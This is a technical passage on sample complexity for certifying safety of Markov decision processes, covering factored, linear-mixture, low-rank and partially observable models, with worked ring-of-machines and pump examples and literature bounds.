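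When the two values stay far apart, the analyst can use the worst-case model to choose where to sample next, by simulating the policy in that model and listing the pairs visited on the way to failure. A pair with 20 observations and a one-in-a-million share of δ has a Hoeffding interval that extends 0.6 to either side, so the bound there comes almost entirely from missing data.

Four times as many observations of the relevant pairs should roughly halve the distance between the robust and optimistic values. If the distance hardly changes, the new data may be coming from other pairs, for instance because the logging policy never takes the action in question or because a single run has entered a region it cannot leave. Without a time limit, an interval that still includes zero can also keep the distance from shrinking much.

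The problem can also be how the tool divides δ among its checks. Kueffner and colleagues show that if each check gets half the share of the one before and the checks are evenly spaced, the intervals never shrink to zero. With a check every 100 samples, the half-width of a Hoeffding interval always stays above 0.058. Giving the i-th check a share proportional to 1/i² fixes this.

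## Use independence between parts of the state

In the ring, a machine's next condition depends only on itself and its two neighbours. A flat table doesn't use this structure, so it learns each machine's behaviour separately for each of the 131,072 combined conditions of the other seventeen machines. A factored MDP learns it once, which cuts the data needed from 3.2 × 10^15 observations to under 7 million, but requires an assumption about the system that is hard to test.

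### Count the unknowns

A state in a factored MDP is a list of n variables. The next value of each variable depends on the action and on a few variables in the current state, called its parents. Given the current state and the action, the variables take their next values independently of each other:

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_i\big(s'_i \mid \text{parents}_i(s), a\big).$$

A context is one combination of parent values. A variable with k possible values has k − 1 unknown probabilities per context, and the model's total is the sum over all contexts and variables. Each machine in the ring has three parents (itself and its two neighbours), which gives eight contexts with one unknown probability each. A reboot adds none, because its result is known. Twenty machines therefore have 160 unknown probabilities, compared with 2.3 × 10^13 entries in the flat table.

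### Errors of the factors add up

Suppose a model has two variables with true distributions P and Q, and estimates P̂ and Q̂. Writing ⊗ for the joint distribution of two independent variables,

$$\hat P \otimes \hat Q - P \otimes Q = (\hat P - P)\otimes \hat Q + P \otimes (\hat Q - Q).$$

The probabilities in Q̂ and in P each sum to 1, so the first term on the right has L1 norm equal to the L1 error in P̂, and the second has L1 norm equal to the L1 error in Q̂. The joint L1 error is at most the sum of these two errors. Adding variables one at a time extends the bound to any number of variables.

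If the estimated probability that a machine is up is off by e, so is the probability that it is down, which makes an L1 error of 2e. Over twenty machines this adds up to 40e, so a joint error of 0.1 allows e = 0.0025. With δ = 0.01 shared among the 160 probabilities, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(2\cdot 160/0.01)}{2\cdot 0.0025^2} \approx 830{,}000$$

observations per context. Every transition shows one context of every machine. If the eight contexts come up equally often, 6.6 million transitions are enough. Over 50 steps, the swap argument needs rows fifty times as accurate, which takes 17 billion transitions, compared with 8 × 10^18 for the flat table.

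Adding L1 errors is pessimistic, because independent errors partly cancel. In *Testing Bayesian Networks* (2016), Canonne, Kane and colleagues instead add Kullback–Leibler divergences, which grow with the square of the error, and convert the total to an L1 bound with Pinsker's inequality. This bound on the joint error grows with √n rather than n. For probabilities near one half, e = 0.011 would be enough for the ring and would take a twentieth of the data. Near 0 or 1, the same absolute error produces more divergence, so the analyst needs narrower intervals there. *Robust Learning of Fixed-Structure Bayesian Networks* (2016) has a similar bound that weights each squared error by how often its context occurs.

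### What ideal coverage assumes

The figure of 6.6 million assumes that every machine is in each of its eight contexts for exactly an eighth of the transitions. An analyst with a sampling oracle can arrange this by choosing which states to sample. There are eight patterns of four machines with an even number down, and repeating each pattern five times around the ring gives eight states. Across these states, any three neighbouring machines go through all eight combinations of up and down once each. Sampling each state 830,000 times without a reboot therefore gives every machine 830,000 transitions in each context.

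*Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) gives a general method for such shared sampling. It groups variables whose parents do not overlap and samples each group together. The ring needs four groups with eight contexts each, or 32 states, which is four times the minimum but a fifth of what sampling each machine separately would take. For discounted planning, the paper's bound has the same form as the flat one, with 32 in place of the 22 million state-action pairs.

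Ordinary runs cover the contexts less evenly. If a machine's rarest context makes up a fraction f of the transitions, the analyst needs about 830,000/f transitions in total, so a context that comes up once in 10,000 transitions raises the total to 8.3 billion. A context that never comes up stays unknown, as a missing pair does in a flat table, but checking 160 contexts for gaps is much easier than checking 22 million pairs.

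Juba and Stern (2022), in *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, avoid the coverage problem by settling for a weaker guarantee, that the learned model's chance of reaching the goal is nearly as high as that of the policies that produced the log. Their algorithm uses a polynomial number of logged trajectories to learn an interval for each factor that contains the true value with high probability.

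### The number of parents sets the price

The number of contexts doubles with each additional binary parent. For a ring in which each machine had more parents, the same calculation gives:

| Parents per machine | Contexts per machine | Observations per context | Transitions with ideal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 830,000 | 6.6 × 10^6 |
| 5 | 32 | 941,000 | 3.0 × 10^7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.2 million | 1.2 × 10^9 |
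| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.8 million | 1.9 × 10^12 |

Even with twenty parents, learning the uncertainty set takes about 1,700 times less data than with the flat table, because the machines still fail independently and a reboot affects only one of them.

No method can avoid this exponential growth. Canonne and colleagues prove this using an example in which d random binary variables select one of 2^d unrelated distributions over the remaining variables. Within each distribution, the remaining variables are independent. Learning one distribution takes order n/ε² samples, and these give no information about the others, so the total is of order 2^d n/ε². Their upper bound matches this up to logarithmic factors.

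Looking only for a good policy doesn't help either. In *Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure*, Rosenberg and Mansour (2020) gave the first lower bound on regret that is exponential in the number of parents. They hide a separate choice problem in each context and arrange the transitions so that each step gives information about only one problem, so the learner can't learn about all the variables at once the way it can in the ring.

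For a known structure, *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (2014) gave the first near-optimal regret bounds, which depend on the sizes of the factors instead of the number of states. Let X be the number of combinations of parent values and actions for each variable. The bound that Tian, Qian and Sra proved in *Towards Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2020) implies that order n²HX/ε² steps are enough to bring the average loss per step below ε. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) reduces n² to n, which matches Rosenberg and Mansour's lower bound in n and X, up to a logarithm.

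### An uncertainty set for each factor

In *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker build a credal set for each context of each variable. The set for a whole transition contains every product of one distribution from each variable's set.

This product set is usually not convex. Suppose one machine fails with probability p between 0.2 and 0.6, and another with probability q between 0.1 and 0.3. Mixing the joint distributions for (p, q) = (0.6, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.1) in equal parts gives a 0.10 chance that both machines fail. In this mixture, the machines' individual failure probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2, so independence would require a 0.08 chance that both fail. The mixture therefore lies outside the set. Because the set is not convex, linear programming cannot search it directly.

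For a fixed q, the expected value is linear in p, so the worst p is at an end of its interval. The same holds for q with p fixed. Checking every combination of endpoints therefore still finds the exact worst case, but with twenty machines there are about a million combinations in every state.

Interval arithmetic, which takes less computation, multiplies the bounds. The chance that both machines fail then lies between 0.02 and 0.18, and the chance that only the second fails lies between 0.04 and 0.24. A distribution can reach both upper limits at once, which gives the second machine a failure probability of 0.42, above the limit of 0.3 set by the data. *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (2024) proves that multiplying bounds always gives a set that contains the product set, so the result is valid but may be loose.

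Schnitzer and colleagues recommend McCormick relaxations, which keep p and q as variables in the linear program. Since p is at least 0.2 and q at least 0.1, (p − 0.2)(q − 0.1) cannot be negative, and therefore

$$pq \ge 0.1p + 0.2q - 0.02.$$

Three similar inequalities complete the description of one product. Under these constraints, a 0.18 chance of joint failure is possible only if p = 0.6 and q = 0.3, which rules out the distribution above.

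They compared the methods on seven systems with six interval widths each. McCormick matched the exact value in all 42 cases, to the precision reported, although they have no proof that it always will. Interval arithmetic gave looser guarantees as the intervals widened. For two aircraft avoiding a collision, it guaranteed a success probability of 0.65 instead of the exact 0.73 when each probability was uncertain by 0.025, and 0.004 instead of 0.04 when the uncertainty was 0.1. They report the second gap as 900%, but dividing by the exact value, as they do for their other figures, gives 90%. With the smaller uncertainty, checking all endpoints took 42 minutes, McCormick took 44 seconds and interval arithmetic took 6 seconds.

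In the learning tests, a flat learner first processed a million trajectories. The table shows how many trajectories the factored methods needed to guarantee the same value, all at 99.99% confidence. The L1 method adds the radii of the factors' L1 balls.

| System | L1 balls | Interval arithmetic | McCormick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 300,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Frozen lake, two agents | 120,000 | 36,000 | 16,000 |
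| Stock trading | 550,000 | 150,000 | 70,000 |
| Ring of ten machines | 750,000 | 45,000 | 13,000 |
| Two drones | 9,600 | 21,000 | 1,300 |

On the aircraft problem, the flat learner guaranteed a success probability of 0.50 from 60,000 trajectories of 15 steps. The method for computing the worst case matters about as much as the factored structure. On the ten-machine ring, factoring saved only a quarter of the data with L1 balls but nearly 99% with the McCormick method.

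All these methods still give somewhat loose guarantees, because the same unknown probability appears in many states and the recursion can use a different worst-case value in each. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) obtains tighter guarantees by placing the uncertainty on the shared parameters.

### Few samples do not make planning cheap

A compact model can still have a complicated value function. Whether ten machines will be down within 50 steps depends on the state of all twenty, so backward recursion still has to visit every state. Rosenberg and Mansour point out that finding the best policy can take exponential time even if the model is small. Tian and colleagues' planning step takes as much computation as in a flat MDP. The McCormick program for the ring has about 80 million constraints for a single state in which the administrator reboots nothing.

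An analyst can avoid the recursion if the policy is fixed. With 17 billion transitions and ideal coverage, the estimated model's error over 50 steps is at most 0.05. Simulating the policy in that model 26,492 times adds a sampling error of at most 0.01, so the result is within 0.06 of the true failure probability.

### Learn which variables are parents

If the parents are unknown, the analyst can look for them in the data. For each variable, Rosenberg and Mansour consider every possible set of parents up to a given size. If a set contains the true parents, adding other variables to it should not change its predictions by more than sampling error, so they drop any set whose predictions change by more than that.

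Each machine in the ring has 1,140 possible sets of three parents. When the structure must be learned, the proven bound on regret is about 3,200 times the bound for a known structure, so reaching the same average loss could take ten million times as many steps. The paper leaves open whether that many steps are necessary. In its test on a ring of four servers, the method did about as well as one that knew the structure, but with four servers there are only four possible sets of three parents. Three older algorithms also need a number of samples exponential in the number of parents, according to *Off-policy evaluation for MDPs with unknown structure* (2015).

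In principle, the search needs much less data. Canonne and colleagues fit a model for every possible structure and compare the models in a tournament, which requires extra samples in proportion to the logarithm of the number of structures. The ring has 1,140^20 possible structures, and the logarithm of that number is only 141, so not knowing the structure would roughly double the data needed. But the tournament would need a model for each structure, which is too many to compare in practice.

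*Information-theoretic limits of Bayesian network structure learning* (2016) proves a lower bound on the number of samples that grows with k log n for n variables with k parents each. The bound is no smaller when the variables come in known layers, as the current and next states do. With a sampling oracle, the method in *Provably Efficient Causal Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Systematic Generalization* (2022) also needs a number of samples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables, but it finds only dependences above a chosen strength, and the weaker ones remain as errors in the model.

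### A hidden common cause

A factored model can have the right parents for each variable and still give the wrong joint probabilities. Suppose two machines share a power supply that the state does not record. At each step, the supply trips with probability 0.05 and takes both machines down. Otherwise, each machine fails independently with probability 0.05. Each machine then fails with probability 0.0975, and both fail together with probability 0.052. A factored model multiplies the separate probabilities, which gives a joint failure probability of only 0.0095.

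More data makes the certificate worse because every model in the set assumes that the two failures are independent, and they are not. The upper bound on joint failure is the product of the two intervals' upper limits. With few observations, the intervals are so wide that this bound is above the true probability. After about 174 observations, at 99% confidence, the bound falls below the true probability, and after 10,000 it is 0.013, a quarter of the true value. Both intervals are correct, but the set excludes the true model however much data is collected.

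Lu and colleagues divide the error of a wrong factorisation into a part from missing parents and a part from variables that move together, as they do here. More samples cannot remove the bias from either. Their formula measures this bias by the largest error in a single transition probability, which can be small even when the total error over many successors is large. Suppose the twenty machines' next states were uniformly random except that an even number were always down. A model with independent machines would be off by less than one in a million in every transition probability, but by 1 in L1 distance. Any nineteen of the machines would still be independent, so checking them would not reveal the problem.

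Testing for every such dependence takes many samples. Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2023) show in *Near-Optimal Degree Testing for Bayes Nets* that checking whether n binary variables fit any network with few parents per variable takes order 2^(n/2)/ε² samples, where ε is a total variation distance. For twenty machines and ε = 0.05, that is about 410,000 samples for a single state and action, ignoring constants. *Independence Testing for Bounded Degree Bayesian Network* (2022) gives a lower bound of order 2^(d/2) n/ε² if the analyst assumes that any remaining dependence involves at most d parents per variable. In the same example with d = 3, that is about 23,000 samples.

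A shared power supply is much easier to find, because checking machines two at a time reveals it. In 1,000 transitions with both machines running, two that share a supply would fail together about 52 times, whereas independence predicts 9 or 10. The ring has only 190 pairs to check. Engineers can also look for shared power, cooling and software in the design.

Shared software can produce very strong dependence. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one AI agent handed work to another. When the two agents used the same language model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. Bhardwaj et al. also prove that a certificate based on a fitted but wrong model of the dependence eventually fails as data accumulate.

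However two machines depend on each other, the chance that both fail is at most the smaller of their separate failure probabilities. For the machines on the shared supply, that gives a valid bound of 0.115 after 10,000 observations. A better option is to treat the two machines as one variable with four values, which lets the model represent their joint failures correctly. If the machines are neighbours, the combined variable has four parents and 48 unknown probabilities, compared with 16 for the two machines modelled separately.

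## Use linear or low-rank structure

A factored model stays small by limiting how many others each variable depends on, while a linear model does so by building every transition distribution from the same d components. The amount of data a linear model needs depends on d instead of the number of states S, so the state space can even be infinite. The literature has three versions of the linear model, which differ in what the analyst must know beforehand.

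In a linear mixture, the analyst knows d complete transition laws, for instance from d simulators. The true law is a weighted sum of them, and only the weights θ are unknown:

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \theta_i\, P_i(s' \mid s,a).$$

In a linear MDP, the analyst knows d numbers φ for each state-action pair, called its features. They multiply d unknown measures μ, which all pairs share. A measure gives each next state a weight, which may be negative:

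$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i(s,a)\, \mu_i(s').$$

A low-rank model has the same formula, but the analyst doesn't know the features either. It is called low-rank because the transition table, written as a matrix with one row per pair, has rank at most d.

| | Linear mixture | Linear MDP | Low-rank model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known beforehand | d transition laws | features of each pair | a class of models that contains the true one |
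| Unknown | d weights | about dS numbers | features and measures |
| What the data bound | the whole model | averages of a limited class of functions | average error over the data |

A model can have few parents per variable without being low-rank. If the machines in the ring failed and recovered independently of each other, 40 probabilities would fully describe their behavior without reboots, but the corresponding transition matrix would normally have full rank, 1,048,576.

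### Fit the weights of a mixture by regression

Choose a function V that gives each state a number between 0 and 1, such as the chance of failure from there. For each pair, let x(s, a) be the list of V's averages under the d known laws. The true average is then θ · x(s, a), and each observed V(s′) equals this average plus noise with mean zero. Estimating θ is therefore a linear regression, which Ayoub, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression*, use to build a set of plausible models. With a small penalty λ that keeps the estimate stable, the solution is

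$$\hat\theta = \Sigma^{-1}\sum_i x_i V(s'_i), \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_i x_i x_i^\top.$$

Writing η_i for the noise in observation i, the error is

$$\hat\theta-\theta = \Sigma^{-1}\Big(\sum_i x_i\eta_i - \lambda\theta\Big).$$

The natural way to measure this error is the length ‖v‖_Σ = √(vᵀΣv), which gives more weight to directions with more data. If the analyst fixes the x_i in advance and the noise has variance at most σ², the noise part of the error has a mean squared length of at most

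$$\sigma^2\sum_i x_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}x_i \le \sigma^2 d.$$

The sum is the trace of a d × d matrix whose eigenvalues are all below 1, so it cannot exceed d. The typical error therefore has length σ√d. The number of states does not appear, because a row's S probabilities enter the regression only through d averages.

The uncertainty set is the ellipsoid of all weights within some radius β of the estimate, measured in this length. Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes*, quote a radius by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues that remains valid when the analyst chooses V and the pairs after seeing earlier data:

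$$\beta = R\sqrt{d\,\ln\frac{1+tL^2/\lambda}{\delta}} + \sqrt{\lambda}\,\|\theta\|.$$

Here t is the number of observations, L is the maximum length of any x, and R is 1/2 for values between 0 and 1. The bound holds for all t simultaneously, so the analyst can stop whenever the ellipsoid is small enough.

The prediction at a pair with averages x is off by at most β√(xᵀΣ⁻¹x). Sampling the best choice of pairs keeps xᵀΣ⁻¹x at or below d/t everywhere. Since β is of order σ√d, the error is at most of order σd/√t, so the data needed for an error of ε grow as d²/ε².

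### Two laws for the ring

Suppose the ring's operators have two simulators, one for normal days and one for heat waves, and each real step follows one or the other at random with unknown weights. Let V be the chance that ten machines are down later in the run. At pair A, V averages 0.2 under the normal-day simulator and 0.6 under the heat-wave simulator. At pair B, it averages 0.6 and 0.2, respectively. The analyst samples each pair 5,000 times and finds averages of 0.32 at A and 0.48 at B, which fit weights of 0.7 for the normal-day simulator and 0.3 for the heat-wave simulator.

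With λ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the radius β is 3.54. The matrix Σ has eigenvalue 3,201 in the direction that changes both weights together and 801 in the direction that raises one and lowers the other. The set is therefore an ellipse with half-axes of 0.063 and 0.125. The weights must sum to 1, which leaves only a line segment of the ellipse, where the weight of the heat-wave law is between 0.21 and 0.39. At a pair where V averages 0.1 under the first law and 0.9 under the second, the true average must lie between 0.27 and 0.41, even if nobody has sampled that pair.

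The ellipse is an uncertainty set over whole models, because each pair of weights fixes all 22 million rows. It is valid for any policy and any property. If the weight is off by 0.001, every row is within 0.001 of the true row in total variation distance, and the failure probability over 50 steps is off by at most 0.05. Reaching this accuracy takes about 120 million samples of A and B in total. The factored model needed 17 billion transitions for the same accuracy, and the flat table needed 8 × 10^18.

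For a verifier, the worst average over the ellipsoid has a closed form:

$$\max_\theta\, \theta\cdot x = \hat\theta\cdot x + \beta\sqrt{x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x}.$$

Zhou and colleagues use this formula to find the highest plausible reward. If V is a failure probability, the formula gives an upper bound on the risk. All pairs share the same weights, so the set is not rectangular, and the recursion's bound is valid but can be loose. With only two laws, the analyst can instead compute the failure probability over a fine grid of weights. With either method, the analyst can discard weights that produce negative probabilities.

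The calculation can still be slow because each x requires averaging V over all successors under every law. He, Zhao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* that this can be intractable in general.

The analyst can combine ellipsoids from different data. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) intersects two confidence sets, so the error is no larger than the ellipsoid from the new runs alone would allow. The set also stays valid when the reward changes. *Near-Optimal Dynamic Regret for Adversarial Linear Mixture MDPs* (2024) uses the same kind of ellipsoid when an adversary chooses the rewards.

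### Good decisions from a bad model

An ellipsoid is valid for every V but tight only in directions that the regression has covered. Ayoub and colleagues show how large this difference can be with a small test system called WideTree. The learner first chooses between two states. Every path from one state earns a reward of 1 and every path from the other earns nothing, so the many later transitions don't matter to the decision. Their method soon chose correctly almost every time, although its estimate of the transition probabilities remained poor.

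In another test system, RiverSwim, the same method did learn accurate probabilities, but the paper calls this an accidental feature of that environment. A learner's high reward is therefore not evidence that its model can support a safety certificate. A verifier should use the whole ellipsoid, which stays wide where the data are uninformative, and collect data for several different functions V.

### Why a linear MDP gives no tight credal set

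In a linear MDP, each of the d measures assigns a separate number to every next state. For the ring with d = 100, this gives about 100 million unknown numbers. If each of 100 state-action pairs isolates a different measure, their rows can be 100 unrelated distributions. Learning them to within an L1 error of 0.1 can require at least 70 million samples, by the hidden-bit argument for flat tables, while the Weissman inequality gives 1.5 × 10^10 as a sufficient number. Both numbers grow in proportion to dS. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019) note in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that with infinitely many states, no finite sample can show that the estimated and true transitions are close in total variation distance.

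Their guarantee avoids this problem by covering only the functions that their planner can produce. These have the form

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\max_a\big[w\cdot\phi(s,a)+\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)}\big],\,H\Big\},$$

where the vector w and the matrix Λ⁻¹ together contain about d² adjustable numbers. The matrix Λ plays the role of Σ, with features in place of averages. Controlling the error for all these functions takes far less data than controlling it for every set of next states.

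A verifier can use the same approach when the policy and bad set are fixed in advance. The average of any V over next states is linear in the features, so each step of the backward recursion is a regression with d unknowns. The result bounds one property without a credal set, but it doesn't cover a bad set chosen after seeing the data. Covering every policy can make the amount of data needed depend on S again, as in Yin and Wang's example.

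Features for the next states as well would solve the problem. Ayoub and colleagues describe a model by Yang and Wang with known features φ and ψ and an unknown matrix M:

$$P(s' \mid s,a)=\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}\,\phi_i(s,a)\,\psi_j(s').$$

This is a linear mixture in which each product φ_iψ_j is one of the known laws. Regression then gives an ellipsoid for M, which defines a true uncertainty set over whole models.

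### What a low-rank model guarantees

When the features are unknown, the analyst has to assume that the true model belongs to some known class. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (2026) calls this realisability and describes it as a standard assumption. A common method fits the model in the class that gives the data the highest likelihood. If the class contains M models, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared total variation error, averaged over the distribution of the n samples, is at most

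$$\frac{2\ln(M/\delta)}{n}.$$

For a class of 10^30 models and δ = 0.01, about 1.5 million samples bring this average down to 0.0001. That corresponds to a typical error of 0.01, but the estimate for a pair that makes up one sample in 10,000 could still be completely wrong, and almost every pair in the ring is rarer than that.

Low-rank structure extends this average guarantee to other policies. The probability of each state at step h depends on the policy only through its average feature vector at step h − 1, which has d entries. If the data-gathering policies cover all d feature directions and try every action, an error that is small on average under them is also small on average under any other policy.

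*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) turns such average errors into a certificate for one policy at a time. For a fitted model and a policy π, it defines an upper bound U on the error in π's value for any reward with a total of at most 1. A reachability probability is the value of such a reward, so adding U to its estimate gives a valid upper bound. The method accepts a policy only if the estimated cost plus U stays within the limit. It also uses this test to choose exploration policies, starting from a policy already known to be safe, so with high probability they all have expected costs within the limit. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) also learns the features while requiring the final policy to satisfy constraints.

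*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a sample size for low-rank models that is polynomial in H and the rank and grows as 1/ε². The formula omits the number of actions, but the required sample size must depend on it. For example, suppose that in one state every action succeeds half the time, except for one that succeeds slightly more often. The transition matrix has rank 2 however many actions there are, yet the learner must try them all to find the better one. If the features were known, the learner could use them to identify that action.

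### Current rates

In the table, ε is the error in a total reward of up to H, and logarithms are left out.

| Setting | Enough | Necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Linear mixture, one reward | d²H³/ε² runs | d²H³/ε² runs |
| Linear mixture, every reward, same laws at every step | d²H²/ε² runs | d²H²/ε² runs |
| Linear MDP, one reward | d²H³/ε² runs | d²H³/ε² runs |
| Linear MDP, every linear reward | d²H⁵/ε² runs | d²H²/ε² runs |
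| Linear MDP, discounted, sampling oracle | d²H³/ε² samples | d²H³/ε² samples |

The one-reward rates for runs come from the regret bounds of Zhou and colleagues for mixtures and of He and colleagues for linear MDPs. These rates give the number of runs needed to bring a learner's average loss below ε. He and colleagues also found a technical error in an earlier published proof of the linear MDP rate. The proof has since been repaired.

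*Optimal Horizon-Free Reward-Free Exploration for Linear Mixture MDPs* (Zhang, Zhang and Gu, 2023) established how many runs linear mixtures need when the same data must work for every reward. If the total reward is at most 1, as it is for a reachability probability, order d²/ε² runs are enough, and the horizon matters only through logarithms. The matching lower bound uses an example with three states. An action is a list of d − 1 signs, and each sign that agrees with a hidden list raises the chance of reaching the rewarding state by a small amount Δ. For all the signs together to change the expected reward by about ε, Δ has to be about ε/d. Detecting the effect of one sign takes order 1/Δ² runs, which is order d²/ε².

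For linear MDPs, Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022) proved in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* that preparing for every reward, rather than one known reward, requires no extra factor of d in data. Their lower bound of d²H²/ε² already applies to a single known reward. In a tabular MDP, going from one known reward to every reward multiplies the data by S. The linear guarantee is weaker, though, because it covers only rewards that are linear in the features, which have just d free parameters per step. It does not cover an arbitrary bad set that the analyst names later.

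Work from 2025 mainly concerns how the data are collected and what the policy must satisfy. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives a method with sample complexity of order d²H⁵/ε² that needs only H batches of exploration. For a 50-step task, the operators would change the exploration plan only 50 times. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) assumes a sampling oracle and defines H as 1/(1 − γ). When the policy must satisfy a constraint but may violate it slightly, its method needs order d²H⁴/ε² samples. Weighting observations by their variance saves a factor of H in the unconstrained problem, but it fails here because the combined reward changes at every iteration.

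These rates are poor guides to how much data to collect. Wagenmaker and colleagues' upper bound has a second term, of order d^4.5 H⁶/ε, which is larger than the first unless ε is below about 1/(d^2.5 H). With d = 10, H = 50 and an error ε of 0.5, the second term comes to 10^15 runs, ignoring constants. In Zhang and colleagues' method with d = 10, the proven radius of the ellipsoid after a million runs is about 5,200 standard deviations of the noise, whereas the typical error is about 3.

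A linear bound can also be worse than the flat one. Any flat table is a linear MDP with d = SA, so a d² bound becomes S²A². That is A times the flat rate for handling every reward, which is S²A, and SA times the flat rate for handling a single reward, which is SA.

### Features that are only nearly right

The ellipse for the ring is valid only if the true law is a mixture of the two simulators. The analyst can partly check this with the data. The averages at pairs A and B add up to 0.8 under either simulator, so they also add up to 0.8 under any mixture. If the analyst had observed 0.32 and 0.60, the fitted weights would sum to 1.15. No point of the ellipse would have weights that sum to 1, and the analyst would have to reject the simulators. A good fit is weaker evidence, because the simulators can still be wrong at other pairs.

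If the best mixture is off by up to ζ in total variation distance at every pair, each observation has a bias of up to ζ that does not average out. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these biases can shift the estimate by ζ√t, measured in the norm that defines the ellipsoid, so β has to grow by that much. Even with ideal coverage, the bound on prediction error then never falls below about ζ√d. Ayoub and colleagues mention that a larger radius would cover this case but leave the details to future work.

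For linear MDPs, Jin and colleagues (2019) give a method that uses order d³H⁴/ε² samples to find a policy whose loss is at most ε plus a term of order ζdH². For d = 10, H = 50 and ζ = 0.001, that term is 25, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is half the maximum total reward of 50. They state this guarantee only with constant probability, not with a chosen probability 1 − δ.

The result depends on how one measures the error. In 2020 Du, Kakade, Wang and Yang proved that small errors in the individual transition probabilities are not enough. They also showed that even if the value of every policy is within some error of a linear function, the learner can need exponentially many runs when that error is at least of order √(H/d).

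A binary tree with 50 steps shows why. It has 1.1 × 10^15 leaves, and an accident happens at one of them. Suppose every node gets a random vector with d entries of ±1/√d. If d is about 14,000, some draw of the vectors keeps the inner product of any two different nodes' vectors between −0.1 and 0.1, while each vector's inner product with itself is 1. Suppose also that each action's features are the vector of the node it leads to, and each node's entry in μ is its own vector. The linear formula gives 1 for the true next node and at most 0.1 in absolute value for every other node, so each probability is right to within 0.1.

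This hardly helps the learner find the accident, because the learner still has to try the leaves one by one, even with a sampling oracle. A tree with 100 steps needs only twice as many features but has 10^30 leaves. The total error over all next nodes is enormous and violates Jin and colleagues' condition, so their result does not apply. Checking one fixed policy still needs few samples, because simulation doesn't use the features.

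### Linear values without linear transitions

Some methods assume only that the best achievable values are linear in the features. In 2021 Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári proved that under this assumption some systems require a number of samples exponential in d or H, whichever is smaller, even if the values are exactly linear and the learner has a sampling oracle. Their construction has exponentially many actions, but Weisz, Szepesvári and György later proved an exponential lower bound with only about min(d^(1/4), √H) actions. The assumption relates the best values of different state-action pairs but not their transitions, so samples from one pair may not help predict the next state at another.

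A polynomial number of samples is enough if the learner has a sampling oracle and the best action in every state beats the others by a fixed margin. Wang, Wang and Kakade showed in 2021 that the exponential bound still holds with such a margin if the learner has no oracle.

One can also require the values of all policies to be linear to within an error κ, as in the tree. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2020) proved that a learner with a sampling oracle then needs only order d/(κ²(1 − γ)⁴) samples, if a loss of order κ√d/(1 − γ)² is acceptable. The tree example is consistent with this result because κ√d is about 12 there, which exceeds the largest possible loss of 1.

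## Check whether the state is observed

Every estimate so far relies on a log that records the state before and after each action. Many logs contain only sensor readings. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) models this situation. It has the states, actions and transition probabilities of an ordinary MDP, but the operator sees only an observation o, which the system produces in state s with probability E(o | s). There are O possible observations. A single observation may not identify the state, so a good policy can depend on the whole history. The useful content of that history is the belief b, the probability of each state given everything seen so far. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

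$$b'(s') \propto E(o\mid s')\sum_s P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s).$$

The update requires the transition and observation probabilities, which are exactly what the analyst is trying to learn.

When the state is hidden, counting transitions between observations does not give the transition probabilities between states. Suppose a pump's only reading is "running" or "stopped", which doesn't show whether a running pump is sound or cracked. In each step, a sound pump cracks with probability 0.1 and a cracked pump stops with probability 0.2. The operator replaces a stopped pump with a sound one, and may also replace a running pump. If the operator always waits for a stop, pumps run for 15 steps on average, so "stopped" follows "running" with a frequency of 0.067. If the operator also replaces any pump still running after five steps, the frequency falls to 0.030. Neither frequency is the stopping probability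 of a sound pump (0) or a cracked one (0.2). A narrow interval computed from data collected under the first rule would exclude the frequency under the second.

### Two models that no data can separate

Swapping the two probabilities gives a fast-crack model, in which a sound pump cracks with probability 0.2 and a cracked pump stops with probability 0.1. In both this model and the slow-crack model, the time until a stop is the sum of two independent waits, one that ends with probability 0.1 at each step and one that ends with probability 0.2. The order of the waits doesn't change the distribution of their sum. A replacement pump is sound in both models, so under any given policy the two models produce the same distribution of readings.

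A new pump develops a hidden crack within five steps with probability 0.41 in the slow-crack model and 0.67 in the fast-crack model. Both models produce the same distribution of data, so a set that contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever model is true, contains both with probability at least 1 − 2δ. When it does, the worst-case probability of a crack over the set is at least 0.67, even if the true probability is 0.41 and the log is infinitely long.

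Between the two are models in which a crack occasionally closes again, and these cover every crack probability from 0.1 to 0.2 per step. *Learning Parametric-Output HMMs with Two Aliased States* (2015) proves a similar result for hidden Markov models, which are POMDPs without actions. If two states have the same observation distribution and all transition probabilities are positive, infinitely many models fit equally well.

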